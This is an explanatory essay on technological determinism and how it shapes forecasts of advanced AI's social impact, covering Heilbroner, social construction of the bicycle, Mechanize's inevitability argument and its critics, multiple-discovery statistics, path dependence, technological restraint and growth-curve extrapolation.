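# Technological Determinism and Forecasts of AI's Social Impact

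## What technological determinism claims and where AI forecasts use it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. On this view, each invention leads to the next, and the wishes of any particular inventor, firm or government have little effect on the path. Once a technology arrives, work, politics and family life change to fit it. Social shaping is the opposing view that groups, institutions and interests determine which technologies people build and how they use them.

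Most historians of technology gave determinism up decades ago. It survives in public debate, and many forecasts of advanced AI (AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do) lean on a version of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technologies improve at an accelerating rate.
2. They converge: separate technologies join, so that advances in one serve the others.
3. These combinations generate whole fields that nobody planned.
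4. AI is a technology of this kind.
5. Therefore people should expect surprises from AI, perhaps soon and perhaps large.

The first three premises are claims about history that historians and economists can check. The fourth, which usually goes unstated, applies that history to a new case. Because the conclusion includes the word "perhaps", a decade without any surprise would not refute the argument. Anyone who wants to derive a date or a size from it needs more numbers.

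A determinist thinks that technology follows a fixed course. It is odd to conclude from this that nobody can see where the course leads, since a fixed course would seem to be predictable.

A process can be fixed without being foreseeable. The third premise is only that nobody planned the new fields, which fits determinism, because technology with a logic of its own would not need planners. A determinist can also treat the order of inventions as fixed and leave their dates and effects open. Suppose that five inventions must come in a set order, each impossible without the one before, and that each step takes ten years on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of ten years. If the waits are independent, the fifth invention arrives after fifty years on average, with a standard deviation of ten times the square root of five, or about 22 years.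 A forecaster who knew the order perfectly could still miss the last date by two decades. Knowing the order also would not help the forecaster predict how any of the five inventions will affect wages or elections.

The economist Robert Heilbroner took almost exactly this position in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He held that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue", so that no society reaches the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill. He denied that this allows anyone to draw up timetables of discovery or rule out surprises, but he expected many scientists to venture general predictions of technological capability 25 or even 50 years ahead.

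So the argument is consistent, but it supports only a determinism about the order in which technologies develop. Most of what people want to know about AI is when developments will happen and what effects they will have.

### From the hand-mill to cultural lag

In an often-quoted line from 1847, Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. The historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994) traces the modern debate to that remark in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of essays he edited with Leo Marx. Scholars still disagree about whether Karl Marx was a determinist. According to Chandler's *Technological or Media Determinism*, the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) apparently coined the term "technological determinism".

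The sociologist William Ogburn turned the idea into a theory of social change in a 1922 book. Otis Dudley Duncan explains the theory in *William Fielding Ogburn*, an obituary essay for the Society for the History of Technology. In this theory, inventions are mostly recombinations of things that already exist. They appear once the stock of earlier inventions is adequate, regardless of who is working at the time. The stock tends to grow exponentially, because a larger stock offers more possible combinations, and an invention in one part of life sets off inventions in others. Institutions then have to adjust, but they do so late. Ogburn called this delay *cultural lag* and attributed most of what people call social problems to it.

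Ogburn's work already contains all three historical premises of the AI argument, as well as the expectation of surprise. *Social Change*, a 1924 review, reports his view that growth is irregular though roughly geometric, and that a single invention can cause a sudden spurt by making many later ones possible. As a forecaster, though, Ogburn thought that social trends rarely change direction sharply, because many separate causes feed each of them, and that even a major war may hardly bend them. On that basis he expected average American family income to double between 1950 and the end of the century, barring catastrophe. Forecasters can therefore start from nearly the same premises and expect either surprises or a continuation of the trend.

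Heilbroner revived the subject among historians, and his essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. He asked how a machine could "give" anyone a society and identified two ways. A technology requires a certain kind of labour force. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home and at their own hours, whereas steam-mill workers had to be at the factory when the machinery started. A technology also requires a certain kind of supervision, and more of it as production grows more intricate. Neither requirement fully determines a political system. The Soviet Union used much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Heilbroner was willing to predict that the computer age would give us the technician and the bureaucrat, but he could not say whether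 capitalists or commissars would employ them.

Heilbroner also limited the thesis to one historical period, in which technical change had been unleashed but public control of it was still rudimentary. He reasoned that in a market economy, prices govern the adoption of new machines and nobody in particular decides on it, so people experience technical change as an impersonal force. Competition between states may have a similar effect. His claim is therefore conditional, because stronger public control would reduce the influence of machines on history.

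### Hard, soft and three other meanings

Writers on technological determinism distinguish a hard and a soft form. Smith and Leo Marx describe both in their introduction, as summarised in the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*. Hard determinism holds that the power to change society lies in the technology itself. Soft determinism treats technology as one of several influences within a social, economic, political and cultural setting. Heilbroner called his own view of how machines affect social relations "soft".

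*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) retells a fairly hard determinist explanation, the historian Lynn White's account of medieval farming. Peasants who moved into northern Europe met heavy, wet soil that the light southern plough could not work. They adopted a wheeled plough that cut deep and turned the earth, and it took eight oxen to pull. Because few peasants owned eight oxen, they had to pool their animals, merge their holdings into large open fields and agree on when to plant. A village council therefore took charge, and the medieval manor grew up around these arrangements. The account is persuasive. It starts with soil rather than a machine, and each step follows from the last with little influence from anyone's politics or beliefs.

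The political scientist Bruce Bimber cut the subject up differently, in an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?*. He found three separate ideas travelling under one name:

- On the *normative* account, technology dominates because a society has come to put norms such as efficiency and productivity above its political and ethical values.
- On the *nomological* account, laws connect technological causes to social effects, and what people want makes no difference.
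- On the *unintended consequences* account, technology has effects that nobody foresaw and nobody controls.

Bimber argued that only the nomological account is both technological and deterministic. The normative account puts the cause in people's values, and unforeseen effects need not follow any law. He also thought a nomological theory of history implausible and recommended dropping the word "determinism" from discussions of technology's social consequences.

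Most writers have ignored that recommendation, but the distinction shows where the AI argument shifts from one claim to another. The claim that AI will have surprising effects belongs to the third account. Accepting it takes only the observation that inventors are poor judges of what their inventions will do, not a belief in laws of history. A forecast that AI *will* produce some particular society belongs to the second account and depends on such laws. Evidence that technologies have surprising effects is easy to find, but it does not support a forecast of a particular society, even though both claims are called technological determinism.

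Prominent people make the ambitious claim about AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses US senator Bernie Sanders as its main example. In an October 2025 video lecture, Sanders presented AI and robotics as certain to transform the country, with only the question of who wins and who loses open to dispute. The article complains that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, describes it as a force from outside society, to which people can respond only with "guardrails". Some technologists go further, including the founders of the startup Mechanize, who argue that full automation of work is inevitable.

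Such talk can matter even if it is false. The historian Rosalind Williams, another contributor to Smith and Marx's volume, concluded that people, not machines, create technological determinism by believing in it and acting on that belief. Technology and Society gives the example of Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The letter warned that a nuclear chain reaction would soon be possible, that bombs might follow, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. It helped start the American bomb project, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. A forecast of what others were about to build thus helped bring the bomb into existence, and there is no reason to think that AI forecasts can't have a similar effect.

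### Bicycles and power grids

The bicycle is the standard case against determinism. In 1984 the sociologists Pinch and Bijker, in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, proposed studying machines the way some of their colleagues had begun to study scientific facts. This approach became known as the social construction of technology. Its central rule comes from the sociology of science, where, Pinch and Bijker write, researchers try to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. They would explain the acceptance of X-rays, which exist, in the same way as the rise and fall of N-rays, which do not. Applied to machines, the rule means that historians may not use the common explanation that the winning design worked better, because people disagreed about what counted as working.

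The method starts from "relevant social groups", people who attach the same meaning to an object. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. These groups wanted different things from a bicycle and saw different problems with it, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretative flexibility. Design work continues until the disagreements end, a point called *closure*. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, closure comes when the relevant groups accept that the object works for them.

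Closure can come about in unexpected ways. The lecture notes *The Social Construction* give the example of the air-filled tyre, which Dunlop offered as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration anyway. Then it became clear that air tyres made bicycles faster, and sporting cyclists cared a great deal about speed. The tyre won by solving a different problem from the one Dunlop had offered it for. After 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had a diamond frame and air tyres.

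The bicycle story shows that the standard of success was open to negotiation, but the air tyre really was faster, and no social group had negotiated that. Heilbroner's claim is also on a larger scale. He could accept every detail of the story and reply that some sort of bicycle was bound to follow once workshops could make light, accurate metal parts. The historian Thomas Misa argues more generally in *Does Technology Drive History?* that determinism looks plausible in broad histories but doesn't hold up in detailed ones, while historians who only do detailed work can't see the large trends. He recommends studying the institutions that operate between these two scales.

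Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, proposed that whether social construction or determinism better describes a technology depends on its age. His idea, *technological momentum*, applies to large systems, which are complicated networks of people and devices. *Momentum* gives the electrical system and the airline industry as examples. While such a system is young, social construction describes it well, because people can still decide what it will be for. As it grows, it accumulates investments, trained staff, regulations and customers who depend on it. Its direction becomes harder to change, and determinism then describes it better.

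Hughes had seen the same inertia in the career of Elmer Sperry, one of the inventors of the gyrocompass. Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he repeatedly had to start a business as well as invent a device. Applied to AI, Hughes's theory implies that the degree of determinism changes over time and that early choices matter more. But the theory includes no test for when a system has stopped being young, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether AI can be directed.

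### Three questions

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what people will invent, when they will invent it, and what effects it will have. Heilbroner answered the first with some confidence, declined to answer the second, and partly answered the third. Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle bears on the details of the first, and Hughes's concept of momentum bears mainly on the third. Evidence on one question may not help answer another. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, many centuries before anyone ran a mill on steam, so even a correct forecast of the invention would not have helped anyone predict its use.

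Sanders's lecture shows how easily the three merge. He warned that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs within ten years. That warning combines claims about what will be built (systems able to do all those jobs), when (within a decade) and with what effects (employers will use the systems to dismiss people rather than, say, shorten the working week). Sanders treats the last as open, since he proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. He is close to a hard determinist about the machines and a soft one about their consequences. This position is coherent, but each part needs its own evidence.

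Any answer to "when" also needs a starting point. In December 2026 the strongest public AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, alone or in teams, carrying out long chains of steps towards a goal, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved well-known open problems in mathematics. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, November 2026) describes AI solutions from OpenAI to the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. On a broad test of expert reasoning, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best score of 8%, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The same model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode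 2.0, which grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them.

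## Is the order of inventions fixed?

Heilbroner's "grand avenue" of technical progress has new defenders in the AI industry. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argue that barriers can only delay it.

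Barnett and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence that the order of inventions is fixed. First, inventions depend on earlier inventions. Second, independent inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, a pattern known as multiple discovery. Third, societies with no contact end up with similar technologies. Fourth, governments fail to suppress a technology when it gives its users a large advantage that nothing else can give. Barnett and colleagues conclude that companies will inevitably build AI agents that replace workers altogether, not just tools that assist them. Even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended.

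Some inventions depend on earlier ones. Someone had to learn to grind lenses before anyone could build a telescope. But dependence settles the order only within a single chain of inventions. Inventors can complete two unconnected chains of three inventions each in twenty different orders without skipping a step. Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, makes a practical version of this point in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize. He sees no reason why software for attacking computers must come before software for defending them. He favours *differential technological development*, which means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

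To get from dependence to a fixed order, Barnett and colleagues must also claim that people make each invention soon after it becomes possible. Their AI example is GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it about two years later, in 2022.

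The two-year delay before GPT-4 is short, but GPT-4 is a technology that did arrive, and the delay is measured from when its last prerequisite was in place. For the steam engine, measuring from Hero's version would give a delay of many centuries. A fair test would start from a list of things that had become possible and record how long each one took, including those that nobody has made yet. The growth in computing power also depended on people's choices. Drago points out that Google chose to publish its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI closer by decades. Nobody can check that figure, but if they brought it closer by even a few years, the short delay before GPT-4 reflects an industry that was already hurrying to use every chip it could get, and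 it is a poor guide to inventions in general.

The Aztecs and the Spanish developed in isolation from each other, but when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, the concept of zero, monarchs and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago doubts that explanation because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas used llamas to carry loads but never harnessed them to anything.

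Because Mesoamericans had invented the wheel, it is stronger evidence against a fixed pattern of *use* than against a fixed pattern of invention. The order of inventions is a more direct test, and the two hemispheres developed similar technologies in different orders. People in Mesopotamia and Egypt worked copper long before they wrote, while people in Mesoamerica wrote for roughly a thousand years before metalworking arrived. The Incas ran a large empire with bronze tools and no writing, keeping their records on knotted cords. The sample is small, however, because Old World societies constantly borrowed from each other (the Spanish got zero from India, by way of Arab mathematicians), which makes this close to a comparison of only two cases, one per hemisphere.

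In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, to explain why separate societies drift towards the same technologies. Groups organise and equip themselves in different ways, some of which bring more wealth or military strength. Groups that adopt these ways grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, while groups that refuse them shrink, lose wars or give in and copy their rivals. Over time, the arrangements that remain are those that succeed in economic and military competition, even if nobody in any of the groups wanted them.

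Competition is a better foundation for determinism than the image of a stream in a valley, because it implies when determinism should fail. The pressure is strong where rivals are evenly matched and a technology decides who wins. It weakens where rivals are few or far apart, or where they can reach an agreement and enforce it. Dafoe accepts that social shaping may describe events better at a small scale, so his view is compatible with the bicycle example. But competition can only select among things that already exist, so it explains why a useful invention spreads much better than it explains why someone invented it.

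### What multiple discoveries can prove

Barnett and colleagues rely mainly on multiple discovery to support the claim that somebody will always make the invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines in March and April 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office on 14 February 1876. The office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

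*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases of inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. The list supported Ogburn's view that inventions appear once their preconditions are in place, whoever is at work. But Ogburn and Thomas also held that nobody can know an invention in advance, so the most cited early case for inevitability offered no help with forecasting. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) notes that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiple independent discovery for at least a century and a half. Merton's own collection had reached 261 cases by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025).

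Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. He held that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He took scientists' great concern with priority as a sign that they know others are close behind. Brooke, a historian of science, sums up this view by calling single discoveries "merely forestalled multiples". The claim is plausible for famous problems, but it is hard to test with a list of multiples, because the list leaves out discoveries made only once and those never made.

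The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance alone could produce such lists. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men who each reach up at random. Some apples attract two or three hands and others attract none. If each idea has on average *m* independent discoverers, the share of ideas with exactly *k* of them follows the Poisson distribution:

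share with *k* discoverers = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

With a mean of 1, the share that nobody finds is e^(−1), or about 37%. The share that exactly one person finds is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more.

The multiples are enough to estimate the mean, even though nobody can count undiscovered ideas. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triples divided by the number of doubles equals *m*/3. Merton's list has 51 triples and 179 doubles, which gives a mean of about 0.85. Ogburn and Thomas's list has 36 and 90, which gives 1.2. Both are close to Price's value of 1.

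| Independent discoverers | Cases in Merton's list | Expected among 1,000 ideas (mean 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 8 | 1 |

Historians would therefore still find hundreds of multiples even if more than a third of possible discoveries were never made. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took up the model in two studies. According to his summary in *Abstracts 1-199*, the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both lists and implies that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely. He then compared three explanations (the spirit of the age, individual genius and chance) using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age. Simonton found that luck undermines the genius theory as much as the determinist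 one.

A determinist can reasonably reply that an idea nobody finds this year can still be found later. If an idea attracts discoverers at an average rate of one per decade, the chance that nobody has found it is 37% after ten years but only 5% after thirty. On this reading, most of the ideas in Price's missing third are only delayed. The average rate also depends on how many people are working on the problem. With five times as many, it rises to five per decade, and fewer than 1% of ideas remain unfound after the first ten years.

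Whether a discovery is inevitable depends on how many capable people are trying to make it, as Merton recognized. He wrote that inevitability holds "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". These are hard to identify because historians know who made a discovery but rarely how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton warned that if a funder tries to avoid duplication by giving only one grant for each problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

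The last row of the table is further evidence of this. Merton found eight cases with six or more discoverers where the model predicts about one, which suggests that a few ideas attract many researchers and most do not. Direct measurements also show low rates of independent discovery. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of the research, cites a 1966 survey in which 1.2% of scientists reported that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in a shared database, Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery. The rate is far lower for US patents, where formal disputes over who invented first amounted to about 0.02% of the applications that led to patents.

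Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer dropped the idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. But more researchers work on problems that look important beforehand. The protein group that attracted the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical one. If the yearly chance is 10% for an important idea, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree with a sturdy trunk, whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were looking for them.

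These calculations assume that the yearly chance stays constant, which may be wrong in either direction. Wars provide a check that does not need this assumption. The First World War split science into two camps, and scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85% relative to the pre-war share. The titles of the two camps' papers grew less alike with each year of fighting, whereas they should have stayed on similar topics if research followed a fixed path. The war also changed what each side needed to study, so isolation may not be the whole cause. The Cold War produced a longer separation. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

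The value of advanced AI is unusually obvious, and many well-funded teams are trying to build it. If any one laboratory closed, others would very probably carry on, so Barnett and colleagues have a strong case that advanced AI will be developed. They also claim that it must take the form of autonomous replacements for workers. Multiple discovery offers little support for this more specific claim, so it has to rest on arguments about competition.

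### Early choices that stick

Competition between the same technologies can produce different winners. Path dependence means that early, sometimes accidental, choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. The economist Brian Arthur published the standard model of it in 1989. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning each becomes more attractive as more people use it, because users can share skills and spare parts and makers learn from experience.

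Suppose each buyer values the technology they prefer, A or B, at 10 points and the other at 8, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds half a point to its value. While the two are roughly level, people follow their tastes. Once A leads by five buyers, its extra 2.5 points outweigh the two-point difference in taste, so everyone from then on chooses A, even those who prefer B. One technology is certain to gain such a lead eventually, but which one depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive.

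The winning technology may also be the worse one. In one of Arthur's illustrations, buyers with identical tastes choose between technologies A and B. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains one point with every ten sales. B is worth only 4 at first but gains three points with every ten sales, so the two would be equal at thirty sales each, and B would be worth more after that. But each buyer picks A because it is worth more at the time, so B never gets those sales.

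The best-known historical example is the keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY layout, which dates from 1870s typewriters, survived because typists learned the layout that offices had and offices bought the layout that typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. On this account, an early accident left the world with an inferior standard.

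In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the story. They found the Navy's experiments poorly designed and noted signs that Dvorak, who served in the Navy and stood to gain from his patent, had been involved in them. A government test in 1956 had found no case for retraining experienced typists. Liebowitz and Margolis argued more broadly that when a much better standard exists, somebody can usually make money by helping people switch, so serious and lasting mistakes should be rare.

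Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on typing speed. But they were disputing whether the market had settled on a bad keyboard, and path dependence does not require a bad one. Several layouts would have worked about equally well, and nothing in the technology or economy of the 1870s required QWERTY rather than one of the others. The story still gives no reason to doubt that someone would have built a typewriter. Like Clancy's figures, it suggests that the details of technological history could have been different, but it does not cast doubt on the broad outline.

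Details can matter enormously. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, compares the route to automation with the end of the British Empire. It treats the independence of Britain's colonies as bound to come sooner or later. Canada and Australia became independent through a slow transfer of power, while India's independence came with the displacement of millions and hundreds of thousands of deaths. Someone who knew only that the colonies would become independent would have missed most of what the people living through it cared about.

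### When restraint works

Barnett and colleagues address two obvious counter-examples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price. They accept human cloning as a case of restraint, but a weak one, because a country that cloned people would wait decades, perhaps centuries, for any competitive benefit, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, and they point to nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them.

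Their other main example is encryption. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, which restricted its export, and promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The policy collapsed within five years, as the software spread worldwide over the internet.

Nuclear weapons fit determinism less well than the essay allows. Nine states have them, although many others have the industry and the scientists to build them. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Restraint failed to prevent the invention, but it has considerably influenced how many states own the weapons and what they do with them.

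The bomb is also harder to reproduce than the encryption program. Anyone with a computer could copy the program for free, but a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, conspicuous plants can produce. A leading AI model is similarly hard to produce, because training it takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. But once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, people can copy them as easily as they copied the encryption program. A government that wants to restrain AI therefore has a much better chance before training than after the weights are published.

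Drago has a good objection to the whole argument about substitutes. Fossil fuels had no affordable alternative for a long time, but governments and investors funded wind and solar power through years of losses until costs fell enough for them to compete. Whether a technology has a substitute therefore depends partly on earlier policy, but Barnett and colleagues treat it as a given. Drago's objection doesn't establish that a substitute for full automation exists, and he admits that he cannot guarantee one. He proposes AI that helps people do their work, powerful systems for narrow tasks, and models that each person controls.

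He also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. If every technology that people gave up counts as one without a decisive advantage, no example can count against the theory. This complaint is fair about the history in the essay but less fair about AI, where Barnett and colleagues name the decisive technology in advance. However, they predict full automation only "in the long run" and give no date by which they could be proved wrong.

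Drago is less convincing when he writes that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to do anything about it. A person can think an event is certain and still want it sooner, as the founders of Mechanize say they do. They are also hiring engineers, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but not a flaw in it.

Other critics of the essay stress how much can depend on one person. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. A different officer might have set off a nuclear war. The critics reason that if history contains many such moments, small differences should accumulate and possible futures should diverge. Petrov's case shows that any claim of inevitability needs the proviso "unless civilisation collapses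 first", but not that the order of inventions would have changed in a world that survived. Critics also cite movable type, which Chinese printers had centuries before Gutenberg and which transformed Europe far more than China, partly because a Chinese printer had to cast thousands of different characters. This is a powerful example of one invention having different effects, but it supports Mechanize's view of which inventions appear, since two societies came up with the same device.

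Another criticism is that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. States and companies might become better at making and keeping agreements, and a civilisation that could act on shared intentions could decide which technologies to pursue. Dafoe's mechanism supports this in principle, because if competition removes the choice, an agreement that binds the competitors restores some of it. Barnett and colleagues have no real answer to this criticism, but the critics lack a reason to expect much better coordination before companies build advanced AI.

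### Forecasts that change the outcome

Merton, who also collected multiples, introduced the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* in a 1948 essay. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts about technology can also help bring about what they predict, although they need not start out false.

The clearest case is Moore's law, the 1965 prediction by the engineer Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry turned it into a published roadmap, which listed what each new generation of chips would require and when. Makers of chip-making machines do not want to invest in the next generation unless chipmakers will be ready to buy it, and chipmakers cannot plan new factories without the machines. The roadmap gave all of them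 the same dates. Each firm also expected its rivals to keep to the schedule and feared falling behind. The doubling continued partly because thousands of engineers were working to a timetable that assumed it would. Physics still had to permit each step, but the regularity is weaker evidence for a technology with "its own logic" than it appears.

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how this happens more generally. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise becomes a requirement. To attract money and allies, scientists or firms announce what a technology will be able to do. If enough people accept the promise, the field is expected to deliver it. Funders ask about progress, and a laboratory that ignores the promise has to explain why. Promoters therefore have a reason to exaggerate. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists, among the causes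 of over-optimism in American military procurement, programme managers who misrepresent a technology's prospects to win resources.

Claims that AI is inevitable can help make themselves true in the same way. An engineer who thinks full automation is harmful but avoidable has a reason to refuse to work on it. If they believe others will build it anyway, refusing seems pointless, and the job may as well go to someone with good intentions. Each engineer who joins for this reason makes full automation slightly more likely. Drago thinks this is why Mechanize makes the argument, since the company needs skilled researchers and they are scarce. Governments can reason in the same way about foreign rivals, as Roosevelt's did after Einstein's letter. Nobody has measured how much such beliefs speed up AI. The effect is probably small for any single essay, and larger when investors, laboratories and ministries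 all plan around the same expectation.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Fears of this kind helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty helped keep the number down, as did American security guarantees, which made it easier for allies to go without a bomb. It would be wrong to call Kennedy a bad forecaster without considering how people responded to such warnings.

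Alarming forecasts about AI had begun to produce a similar reaction by 2026. Senator Sanders, who a year earlier had presented the transformation as certain, introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to prevent part of it. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. If Dafoe is right about competition, a ban in one country would leave its rivals under the same pressure to build.

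The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international agreement instead. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The proposed compact could ease the competitive pressure if the main AI powers joined and could verify one another's compliance. It would regulate the development of advanced AI without forbidding it.

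## Accelerating growth and how far its curves can be extended

Barnett and colleagues may be right that somebody will build advanced AI, but their argument gives no date. Most forecasts with a date come from extending a curve, on the premise that technologies improve at an accelerating rate. People use "accelerating" for several kinds of growth that look alike at first and later diverge enormously.

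### Three curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. For a quantity *x* that grows by 2% a year:

dx/dt = 0.02x, so x = e^(0.02t) if x starts at 1

After 50 years *x* equals *e*, or about 2.7. The yearly increase gets larger all the time, but the percentage does not.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size. A simple case is:

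dx/dt = 0.02x², so x = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.02t) if x starts at 1

This curve also starts out growing at 2% a year, but the rate rises to 4% when *x* reaches 2 and 20% when *x* reaches 10. At year 50 the formula divides by zero and *x* becomes infinite. No real population or economy can become infinite, so the formula must stop being true by then.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, *K*:

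dx/dt = 0.02x(1 − x/K)

While *x* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As *x* approaches *K*, the term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 2.62 | 2.66 |
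| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 200 | 55 | – | 36 | 52 |
| 400 | 2,981 | – | 97 | 749 |

At year 50 the exponential curve and the two logistic curves are within 2% of each other. An observer whose measurements were off by 5% could not tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone whether it was 100 or 1,000. Sceptics often remark that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve. This is surely true of physical quantities eventually, but it does not help predict when the curve will bend.

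### Moore's law and the experience curve

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Researchers have since extended the law to other technologies. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) states it as the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. The main rival hypothesis is the experience curve, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production. It is also called Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s. The cost of Ford's Model T followed this pattern quite well.

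Which of these laws holds matters for policy. If cost depends on time alone, a government that wants cheap solar panels can wait, but if cost depends on production, somebody has to buy the expensive early ones. The laws are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially too. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and that total production grows by 30% a year. Cost then falls by about 8% every year, as the generalised Moore's law would predict.

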